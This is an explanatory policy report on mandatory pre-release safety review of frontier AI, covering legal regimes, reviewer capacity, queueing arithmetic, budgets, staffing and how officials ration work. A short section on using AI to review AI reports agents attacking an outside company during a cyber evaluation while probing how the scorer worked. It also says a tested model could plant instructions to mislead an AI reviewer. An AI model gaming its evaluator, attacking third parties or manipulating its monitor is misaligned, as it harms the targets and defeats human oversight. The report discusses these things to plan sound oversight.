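# Enforcement and Triage in Mandatory Safety Review of Frontier AI Before Release

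## What pre-deployment safety review is and where the law requires it

In a pre-deployment safety review, someone other than an AI model's developer examines the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its release. These reviews cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers usually define frontier models by training computation, the developer's revenue or test results. Reviewers check whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and whether users can get around its safeguards.

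Governments already do some of this work, mostly by agreement with the companies. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, does it. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), but most of the documents discussed below use the earlier name. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and both depend on developers' cooperation.

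In 2026, legislators in Washington and London proposed making review compulsory. Even with a legal duty in place, an agency with more models than testers would have to choose which models to examine and for how long, and someone would have to decide what happens to a developer that releases early or never files. Those decisions can leave a seemingly strict duty with very little effect.

### A model's path through review

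Suppose a developer has nearly finished training a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Review begins when the developer tells the reviewer that the model exists and someone works out whether the rule applies to it. For example, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets a developer ask the federal government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials, using a classified process for testing cyber capabilities.

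The threshold is also secret, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A company therefore cannot tell from public documents whether its next model exceeds the threshold. A threshold based on training computation is easier to apply because the developer can calculate the amount before training ends, though computation is only a proxy for danger.

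Reviewers need access to the model, which at minimum means the same interface that customers will use. With more access, they can test the model with its refusals and filters switched off. The customer version alone makes it hard to distinguish a model that lacks a dangerous skill from one whose refusals and filters hide it. The June order subjects government access to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, all of which protect the developer. It has no matching list of what reviewers must receive. Private evaluation firms are in a weaker position, since the large companies can limit their access and dispense with their evaluations, as the Associated Press noted.

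Then the testers set the model tasks. The spread of agents, which carry out long series of actions with little human prompting, has made thorough testing slower. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only the final booking. An agent can pass that check despite having made a serious mistake along the way, which a tester can find only by going through every step the agent took. A model that passes a quick review might therefore fail a slower one.

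The testers write up their findings for the developer, other officials or the public. CAISI used to publish reports on how safely certain systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. Someone still has to judge from the findings whether a model is safe enough to release. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory vetting, grants that calling a model safe is an assessment rather than a scientific fact. The testing body, a minister, a separate regulator or the developer could decide how much doubt is tolerable. Under the June order, officials may look at the model, but the developer decides whether to release it.

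Developers often release a model in stages. Press accounts, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), have described the order's window of up to 30 days as a period before public release. Under the order's text, however, the window comes before an earlier stage, when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". The two stages can be far apart. *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (TechTarget, 2026) reports that on the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic extended its restricted Claude Mythos Preview model to roughly 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries while still withholding it from the public. A law that requires review "before release" therefore has to specify which stage it means.

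Checks continue after release because users find problems that testers missed. The best-known case so far is Anthropic's Fable 5 model. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued a directive under export controls, the rules that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and access to the model stopped worldwide. According to Sexton, a telephone call prompted the directive, rather than a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions. Forlini reports that it first worked with Anthropic to strengthen security, but Sexton objects that the administration never explained its decision or what had changed.

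Late checks of this kind help only if the developer still controls the model. Once the developer has published the weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), anyone could have a copy, and no order can recall every copy.

### Four duties behind the word "mandatory"

People who call for mandatory review may have quite different obligations in mind.

- A duty to publish obliges the developer to make its safety policy or test results public. The developer can meet it with its own account of its own model.
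- A duty to submit obliges the developer to hand over the model, or information about it, to an authority. The authority may leave the file unopened.
- A duty to be examined means that someone outside the company must actually test the model. It binds the examiner as well as the developer.
- A duty to obtain permission makes release unlawful until an authority has agreed to it.

These duties fail in different ways. A developer breaches a publication duty by issuing a false or incomplete document, and a submission duty by launching without filing. Where the law requires an examination, the agency may well be the one in breach, if it has too few testers to reach every model. A backlog of unread files doesn't hold up a release under a submission duty, but it does under a permission rule, so the developer, its investors and its customers all have reason to press the agency to work faster or examine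 less.

A single law can combine several of them. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first deployment and again after substantial modifications. Deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could also go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so a model could be released without a completed examination. Sexton criticizes a different gap in the pending bills that would license private auditors, which never require anyone to judge, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

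Developers can also come under pressure to take part in a review when no law requires it. Several security executives told TechTarget that a voluntary federal review could become a market expectation, especially for companies that sell to government agencies or operators of critical infrastructure. One of them, Trevor Horwitz of the compliance firm TrustNet, expected participation to become "an unofficial requirement". This forecast is plausible but not an established finding. Such a requirement would bind only the developer, because Section 5 of the White House order rules out any right enforceable in court against the government. A company that felt obliged to submit could not use the order to demand a timely answer, or reasons for an unfavourable one.

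### What binds today

The table shows the legal position in early December 2026. The rows for California, New York, the European Union and China describe the texts as originally adopted, and later amendments may have changed some details. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, but the table does not cover its terms.

| Measure | Who reviews | Before or after release | Power to block | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
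| US executive order of 2 June 2026 and voluntary framework | Federal agencies, if the developer opts in; the NSA decides which models qualify | Before: up to 30 days ahead of release to trusted partners | None under the order | None |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No outside examiner; the developer reports on itself | Report due before or at release; incident reports afterwards | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
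| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect 1 January 2027) | No outside examiner; the developer publishes its safety protocols | Incident reports within 72 hours | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer; the European Commission may run its own evaluation | Developer's duties run before and after; no approval step before release | The Commission can call for restriction, withdrawal or recall | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
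| China, filing of generative AI services | The provider, then the internet regulator and its local offices | Before public launch | Yes, in practice | Warnings, correction orders, suspension of service; fines under other laws |
| China, registration tier | Local offices of the internet regulator | Before public launch | Yes, in practice, with a lighter check | As for filing |
| United Kingdom (no frontier AI statute) | UK AISI, by agreement | Before and after | None | None |

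The American federal arrangement is deliberately the weakest in law. An early, unsigned draft of the order would have made review mandatory, and a later one gave the government up to 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final text allows up to 30 days, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The scope is also narrow, because coverage depends on a benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. A model dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would not meet the definition through that test.

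The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the framework with developers. They finished in August, an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House went over the result with industry on 4 August, and Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. Only participating companies would learn the details, three people familiar with the discussions said in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework, so keeping the framework secret was a choice. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that choice "baffling". The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore lack the document that would show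 what a participating company agrees to and whether officials treat companies alike.

Federal steps since then have also been voluntary. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence. According to a law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), they agreed to internal controls over models in training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form the team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Each auditor works for the company it audits,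 and the Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord.

The US government can stop a model through export control law, as it did with the Fable 5 directive. But federal law does not tie that power to any review. Officials can block a model without examining it, and they have no duty to examine the models they do not block.

State laws require developers to publish safety information. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or at the release of a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and describes how involved outside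 evaluators were. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee compliance.

The European Union's AI Act sets more substantive requirements. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, with access through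 an interface or to source code. Under Article 93 it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine developers that refuse. Because the Commission can choose whether to evaluate a model, one can lawfully go on sale in Europe before any official has examined it, though an official may do so later.

China comes closest to a permission rule. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most public chatbots. The provider cannot lawfully open such a service to the public until the filing is complete. The provider does the first assessment itself. TC260-003, a technical document issued by the national cybersecurity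 standards committee in February 2024, called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for the model to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those sampled. The local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then checks the submission and tests the model with its own questions before the case goes to the national office.

The regulator also runs a lighter tier, registration, for applications that call a model someone else has already filed. The local office handles these and can rely on the earlier assessment of the underlying model. This is a form of triage, which allocates limited review effort by expected risk, so officials spend most of their time on new models and much less on the products built from them. The lighter review is more likely to miss risks the more an application changes the underlying model's behaviour. The Chinese system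 is also an imperfect precedent for frontier safety. The 2024 document largely covers prohibited political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of personal rights, so a service could do well on its questions and still be able to help an intruder break into a power company's network.

### The British proposal for a power to stop

The United Kingdom has a respected testing body, UK AISI, but no power to act on its findings, which is the opposite of the problem in the United States. British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those they consider too risky, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026). Developers work with UK AISI voluntarily.

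On 18 November a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, proposed a remedy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards and lists "pre-release safety evidence" and "power to stop" separately. The separation is sensible because having one does not guarantee the other. UK AISI has evidence but no power to stop a release, and the Fable 5 directive shows that a government with that power can use it on thin evidence.

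A House of Commons select committee found that no law requires an independently scrutinised safety assessment before a high-risk system goes into use. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the companies apply different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. It also wants a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially.

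It recommends a new statutory regulator, separate from UK AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require outside checks of developers' safety claims, order a halt to dangerous training runs and tests, hold back or ban a release, and shut down services already running if nobody can control their risks. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would set the level of acceptable risk, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Keeping UK AISI out of enforcement might help it stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests, but all three bodies would have to coordinate within weeks each time a model raised concern.

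The committee asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session. A select committee can only recommend, and the government's first public moves after the report relied on persuasion. At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement on guardrails, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. Even if a bill follows, its effect would depend largely on which systems are "designated", because the duties in the committee's proposal would apply only to those.

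### The case for and against

Supporters of mandatory review argue that companies can leave a voluntary arrangement whenever review becomes inconvenient, which is presumably when it matters most. They add that governments do not let the makers of medicines or nuclear plants decide alone whether their products are safe enough, and that improvised control is worse for everyone, including developers. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had capabilities similar to Fable 5's but met a very different official response. Opponents worry about delay, since developers ship new models every few months and agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. They also expect review to burden small companies more than established ones, a point Horwitz made to TechTarget even about the voluntary scheme. Their most serious objection is that officials could abuse the power for political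 ends. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware that the government could use its role in early access against companies in conflict with the administration. The Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation the company is challenging in court. Sexton accepts that a statutory power to block releases would carry this danger. But the Fable 5 directive was issued when no mandatory review existed, so the lack of a statute does not prevent political interference either. A statute that fixed criteria, deadlines and a duty to give reasons could leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now, but only if the agency had enough people and time to keep to those terms.

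### Why the evidence has to come from other fields

Frontier AI offers very little evidence of what overloaded reviewers do with a compulsory caseload. Of the measures in the table, only China's makes review a condition of launch, and its reviewers mainly check content. The Commission's enforcement powers are four months old. The American framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many models officials examined, how long they took or what they let pass. The evidence has to come from agencies that have handled compulsory caseloads for decades in drugs, chemicals, patents, securities filings, aircraft and mergers.

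Comparisons with these fields are misleading when they don't distinguish between the four duties. Sexton lists cars with medicines and nuclear technology as things the United States vets before they reach the public. A new medicine does need the regulator's permission, but American car manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal safety standards. The regulator also runs crash tests, which the Associated Press contrasts with the treatment of AI, and publishes the results. Cars are therefore a precedent for self-certification with public testing, not for licensing frontier models.

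Other differences limit which lessons carry over from the older regimes to AI. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but a developer can change a model every week, and new software tools can give an unchanged model new abilities. Patent offices receive hundreds of thousands of applications a year and can learn from their own statistics which kinds need closer review. Frontier developers release far fewer models, and each may differ from the last in exactly the way that matters. A mistakenly approved drug can be pulled from pharmacies, but published model weights cannot be withdrawn. The older regimes are therefore poor guides to how accurate a model test can be or how much harm a wrong decision would do. They are much better guides to how officials act when the law requires them to review everything but they have the staff to review only part of it.

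## Review workload, staff and money

In September 2026, five US developers released at least nine new AI models. This count excludes minor updates and models that companies use only internally, although a review law might cover both. Releases continued through the autumn, and in November Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* listed five recent models from three US companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon.

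A narrowly written law would not cover some of these models, such as Hydrogen, which is small. Even so, the number of models is a better guide to the workload than the number of companies, because reviewers examine models and five developers can produce nine in a month. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, suggests that the government could do the assessments itself because there are only about five frontier developers. Khan acknowledges, though, that volume could grow as versions and internal deployments multiply.

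### What the agencies manage now

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Over the 28 months from January 2024, 40 evaluations average about 1.4 a month. The recent pace was probably faster, since CAISI's first partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date only from 2024. But NIST's total doesn't separate evaluations before release from later ones, and several may have covered the same model.

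There is no later public figure to check this against. In June, administration officials ordered CAISI to stop issuing public reports, but the centre continued to evaluate models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The UK's AI Security Institute evaluated over 30 models in roughly its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That is a little over one a month. Adding the British and American totals would be misleading, because the two bodies presumably test many of the same leading models.

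CAISI's budget is usually reported as about $15 million. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that figure combines up to $10 million that Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026 with part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2027 began in October, so the loan should have ended. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had put UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's. The two ratios are compatible if Transformer used the $15 million figure, and both then imply that UK AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

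Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. UK AISI claims over 100 technical staff, so CAISI probably has a few dozen people. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that number includes lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office's work goes well beyond testing frontier models. It is too early to know how many evaluations the Commission can complete, because its enforcement powers are new.

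### Why delay grows faster than load

A team can miss many deadlines even when it has enough staff for the average workload. Suppose it can complete *m* reviews a month and receives *a* submissions a month. Its utilisation is *a* divided by *m*, which in the long run is the share of its time it spends on reviews. At 80 per cent utilisation the team is idle one day in five, but waits can still be long. Developers don't space out their launches, so three models may arrive in one week, and one difficult review may delay everything behind it. The team can't use idle time from a quiet week to handle a later rush, and the busier it is on average, the fewer quiet weeks it has to clear a backlog.

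Queueing theory gives an exact result for a simple case. Submissions arrive at random, independently of one another. Review times also vary at random, following an exponential distribution with an average of 1/*m* months, and one team takes the cases one at a time in order of arrival. The chance that a case lasts longer than a deadline of *T* months, from submission to finished review, is then:

e^(−(m−a)T)

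In the long run, the chance that a new submission has exactly *n* cases ahead of it is (1 − a/m)(a/m)^n. The team must finish those *n* reviews and then the new one. Averaged over every possible *n*, the total time is exponentially distributed with rate *m − a*. The average time from submission to completion is therefore 1/(*m − a*) months, so delay depends on the team's spare capacity, *m − a*.

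The table applies this to a team that can complete three reviews a month and has a one-month deadline, close to the 30-day maximum in the June executive order.

| Submissions a month | Utilisation | Average time to finish | Cases that overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.7 months | 22% |
| 2.4 | 80% | 1.7 months | 55% |
| 2.7 | 90% | 3.3 months | 74% |

Between the first two rows the workload rises by 60 per cent and the average time by 150 per cent. Once submissions reach three a month, the backlog grows without limit.

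Real review times probably vary less than the formula's exponential distribution implies, which would shorten the waits. Launches may bunch together because rivals respond to one another, which would lengthen them. The formula also assumes that the team finishes every case, however late. This fits default hold, where the developer has to wait for a decision and the case stays in the queue. It fits less well under default release, where the developer may deploy if the reviewer misses its deadline. An agency might then drop expired cases, leaving those reviews unfinished but freeing testers for later submissions, so the formula would overstate overruns.

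September's nine releases would far exceed this team's capacity of three reviews a month. Even if a coverage rule exempted two-thirds of them, the remaining three would take up all of that capacity, and the backlog would keep growing. To keep overruns down to 5 per cent with nine submissions a month, the agency would need capacity for 12. That figure assumes a single team that finishes an average review in two and a half days. Four teams of the original size sharing one queue would have the same total capacity but would overrun in about 13 per cent of cases.

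In both versions the testers would have no model to review for a quarter of the time. They could build new tests then, but only if they could drop that work when a model arrived. An appropriations committee may well see the slack as waste and cut it.

### What a larger budget would buy

Proposals for CAISI's budget range from twice its present appropriation to more than ten times as much. H.R. 9363, a bill to make the centre permanent in law, would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, believes CAISI needs closer to $100 million. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but it prepared the request before the release of Claude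 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

IFP, which published the most detailed costing, put a limited version of CAISI at $26 million a year and a fully equipped one at $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimated that an enlarged centre would cost $67 million to $155 million to run, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up with high-security computing facilities. Sexton asks for at least $100 million a year. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on its institute as a share of the government budget. This comparison is not much use for planning, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a larger budget.

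IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. On that basis, $10 million would pay for at most 28 people and $100 million for roughly 285, if CAISI spent nothing on computing or contractors. Many of them would do work other than reviewing models. The $84 million plan allocates only $13.7 million to monitoring the field and running evaluations, and $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards. The rest covers recruiting experts, international and industry work, support staff, computing and contracts. IFP was costing the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and a legal duty to examine every frontier model would add to that work.

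IFP also assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, eventually freeing engineers to run evaluations. That seems optimistic when models change this quickly. If CAISI had to keep rebuilding its tests, fewer engineers would be free to work through the queue.

The UK's experience is another reason to doubt that reviews would increase in proportion to spending. UK AISI has several times CAISI's money and staff, yet the two have reported similar numbers of evaluations. Their totals may count different things, and UK AISI may examine each model more thoroughly. It also researches safeguards and ways to keep AI systems under control. A legislature that wants more models reviewed would have to fund that specifically, because a testing body can also spend new money on deeper reviews or research.

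Funding would also take time to increase review capacity. Khan argues that at $100 million a year the main constraints would be scarce experts and classified computing environments, since running a finished model costs far less than training one. She warns against making CAISI build several unfamiliar functions at once, such as setting standards and certifying private assessors, because they all need the same experts.

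OpenAI's blueprint would delay mandatory evaluation until CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. This would avoid an immediate backlog, but Congress could postpone the requirement indefinitely by underfunding the agency, unless the law set a start date.

If Congress doesn't provide the money, the Commerce Department could shift some from elsewhere in NIST. IFP points to a research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70 per cent of which is flexible, and suggests drawing on the AI work of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. But that laboratory is shrinking too. CyberScoop reported that its director said it had lost about 89 employees in a year and was down to 289, and that NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 positions since Trump returned to office. Moving money to CAISI would probably weaken other work on security and standards, including work that reviewers rely on.

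### Hiring and borrowing testers

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee that CAISI struggles to recruit because the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies. IFP uses a salary of $195,200 in its model, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and says senior researchers would need more. NIST already has special authorities to pay above that cap. OpenAI has suggested hiring powers like those Congress created for the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Khan objects that such powers would speed up hiring without closing the pay gap.

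UK AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind despite the pay gap. It says it is structured to operate like a start-up within government. It also offers priority access to leading models and substantial computing resources, which may attract researchers who could earn more elsewhere. It would be harder for CAISI to make such an offer while its leadership and position in government are so uncertain.

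In April 2026 CAISI hired Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as its director. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job, but held it for only four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. The administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Supporters of closer White House involvement say it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. But Burns's case gives researchers with industry offers a strong reason not to join.

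Concern about ties to developers is legitimate even if the administration handled this case badly. People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Khan recommends recusal, barriers against conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods between jobs. These rules reduce bias, but they also reduce the number of staff available for a review. If an agency's only specialist in biological weapons has just arrived from Google and must step aside from Google's models, the agency has nobody to test them for that risk. It needs a second specialist from somewhere else, even if one could handle the whole workload.

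Kratsios wants people to come for "tours of duty". Short appointments might appeal to researchers who would never make a career in government, but someone who expects to return to industry in two years has a reason to avoid offending future employers. The agency must also keep training replacements, which takes experienced testers away from reviews.

Secondments from other agencies largely avoid the commercial conflict. Evaluators from across government can already take part in CAISI's tests, and a classified assessment of chemical or nuclear risk may require knowledge that only their agencies have. CAISI has also offered guest researcher arrangements to outside experts, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. IFP considers secondments a stopgap, insufficient even for its limited version of the centre. The lending agency usually keeps paying the salary while losing the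 person's work, so it will want its best people back when its own workload rises. For cyber specialists, that could well happen just as a dangerous new model appears.

CAISI can save some labour by getting tests from outside. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark of the chemistry risks that AI models pose, through a partnership with the centre, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. A ready-made benchmark reduces the work of writing questions, but government testers still have to run it and interpret the results. They also need to know who wrote it, because Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in 2025 and the government could end up judging Meta's models with a test written by a company that Meta partly owns. Private auditors could also add capacity, but they would have a more direct conflict of interest if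 developers paid them.

### Charging developers

Congress could make developers pay for their own reviews, as it does with drug companies, whose fees are tied to deadlines for the regulator. A $100 million annual budget split equally among five companies would cost each $20 million a year. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold at which California's heavier duties begin, would pay 4 per cent of its revenue. Congress would probably have to scale the fee to revenue to avoid driving out smaller competitors.

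A charge for each model would match income to workload more closely. At September's rate of about 108 models a year, the charge would be roughly $930,000 per review. But it would give developers a reason to describe a new model as a minor update, and the agency would lose income whenever it decided that a model needed no review.

An agency funded by fees from so few companies would depend on each of them. If one merged with a rival or stopped releasing models, a large part of the budget could disappear while the agency still had salaries to pay. Companies that paid for reviews would also expect quick answers and would have a stronger case when they complained to Congress about delays. Setting the fee in law and charging it whatever the reviewers find would limit this pressure.

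Voluntary contributions are riskier, because a donor can stop giving after an unwelcome finding. The EPIC Act, a bill that IFP supports, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could fund activities at NIST. IFP says the foundation could support fellowships and partnerships, but CAISI's core work would still need public money. Public money should certainly pay for reviews of the donors' own models.

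### Using AI to review AI

Much of an evaluator's work is reading. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out whether the model solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. Another AI system could read these records first and mark the passages that need human attention. OpenAI's blueprint proposes using AI to help outside assessors with technical assessments.

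If reading takes up 60 per cent of each review and AI makes it five times faster, the team in the earlier example could complete about 5.8 reviews a month instead of three. With 2.4 submissions a month, the share of cases that overrun would fall from 55 per cent to about 3 per cent. But developers can use the same technology to build models faster. If submissions doubled to 4.8 a month, about 38 per cent of cases would overrun, and most of the benefit would be lost.

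The agency would also be relying on the technology it is supposed to examine. The most capable AI reviewers are likely to come from the companies under review. A system made by the same developer may share the tested model's blind spots, since both may have been trained on similar data with similar methods. Using a rival's system avoids some of that overlap but lets a competitor's product influence the result. The agency could run a model with published weights on its own computers, so that no company could withdraw or alter it during a review, but that model might be too weak to detect what a more capable one was doing.

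Models can also target the automated systems that score them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, during a cyber evaluation, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the incident, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A model under test could similarly try to influence an AI reviewer that reads its text by including instructions or misleading explanations.

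Human testers would therefore have to recheck some of the records the AI reviewer had cleared. If they reread 100 randomly chosen records and found no missed problems, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.3 per cent would require rereading about 1,000 records without finding a miss, which would use up much of the time the AI reviewer had saved.

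## How officials ration work that the law makes mandatory

An agency with fewer testers than models has to ration its reviews, even if the law requires one for every model. Political scientists have studied this problem in other public services since the 1970s, in a field called implementation research, which examines what officials do with a law after it passes. They have found that much of a law's effect depends on small decisions that legislators never see, such as which case an official opens first and when the official considers it finished.

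### The arithmetic of many agreements

*The EDA in Oakland* recounts one of the field's founding cases, a job-creation project in Oakland, California. The US Economic Development Administration (EDA) planned to fund an aircraft hangar and a terminal. A private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire minority workers. The money was available, local leaders seemed to support the project and there was little open conflict, yet almost nothing had happened after several years.

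In *Implementation* (1984; first published 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky traced the project's failure to the ordinary difficulty of reaching many separate agreements and then getting people to keep to them. If a project needs *n* agreements, each with an independent probability *p* of going through, the chance that all of them do is p^n, which falls quickly as *n* grows, even when everyone involved is well disposed.

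A model review needs many agreements too. The developer must accept the terms of access, another agency may have to lend a weapons specialist, and a secure computing site must have room for the tests. If a review needs ten such agreements and each has a 90 per cent chance of being reached, the review has only a 35 per cent chance of going ahead as planned.

That figure is too pessimistic if officials can ask again after a refusal. If the second try has the same odds as the first, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the whole review about 90 per cent. But second tries take time. Even without them, ten consecutive agreements taking three working days each would exceed the 30 calendar days in the June executive order. Standing agreements help because an agency can settle access once for many models.

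A tester can also drop the part of the review that needs the difficult agreement. If the weapons specialist is busy this month, the tester can finish on time by running a ready-made chemistry benchmark instead of the classified assessment, but the review then no longer tests the same things.

### How overloaded officials cope

Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, explained why officials make cuts like this routinely. He wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and legal aid lawyers, who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion. He argued that their everyday routines and shortcuts effectively become public policy, whatever the statute says. These workers ordinarily face five conditions:

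- They never have enough resources for the tasks they are supposed to do.
- Demand for the service tends to rise to meet the supply.
- The agency's goals are vague or conflict with one another.
- Nobody can easily measure whether the agency is achieving them.
- Clients have little choice about dealing with the agency, so it can afford to disappoint them.

Lipsky said his analysis depends on these conditions. He noted that legal aid lawyers would behave differently if their office limited each of them to four or five cases at a time.

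Frontier AI review clearly meets three of the five conditions. Testers are scarce, and the agency has to protect the public without holding up an industry that the same government wants to promote. Performance is also hard to measure, because when a reviewer clears a model and nothing goes wrong, the review may have been good or the model may have been harmless anyway. The condition about demand fits only partly. Hiring more testers won't lead developers to train more models, but legislators may well expect deeper tests from a larger agency. The last condition, about clients, fits badly.

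Overloaded officials first try to **limit demand**. Public services rarely charge for entry, so they make access harder in other ways. Lipsky's chapter *Rationing Services*, in the same book, describes a New York welfare office that closed at noon rather than admit more Medicaid applicants than its staff could process. Seven welfare centres in the city cut their acceptance rate for new cases by 17 per cent by asking for more documents and checking claims more closely. An official reviewing AI models could return a filing as incomplete because one test log is missing, or tell a developer that its new version is only an update and needs no filing.

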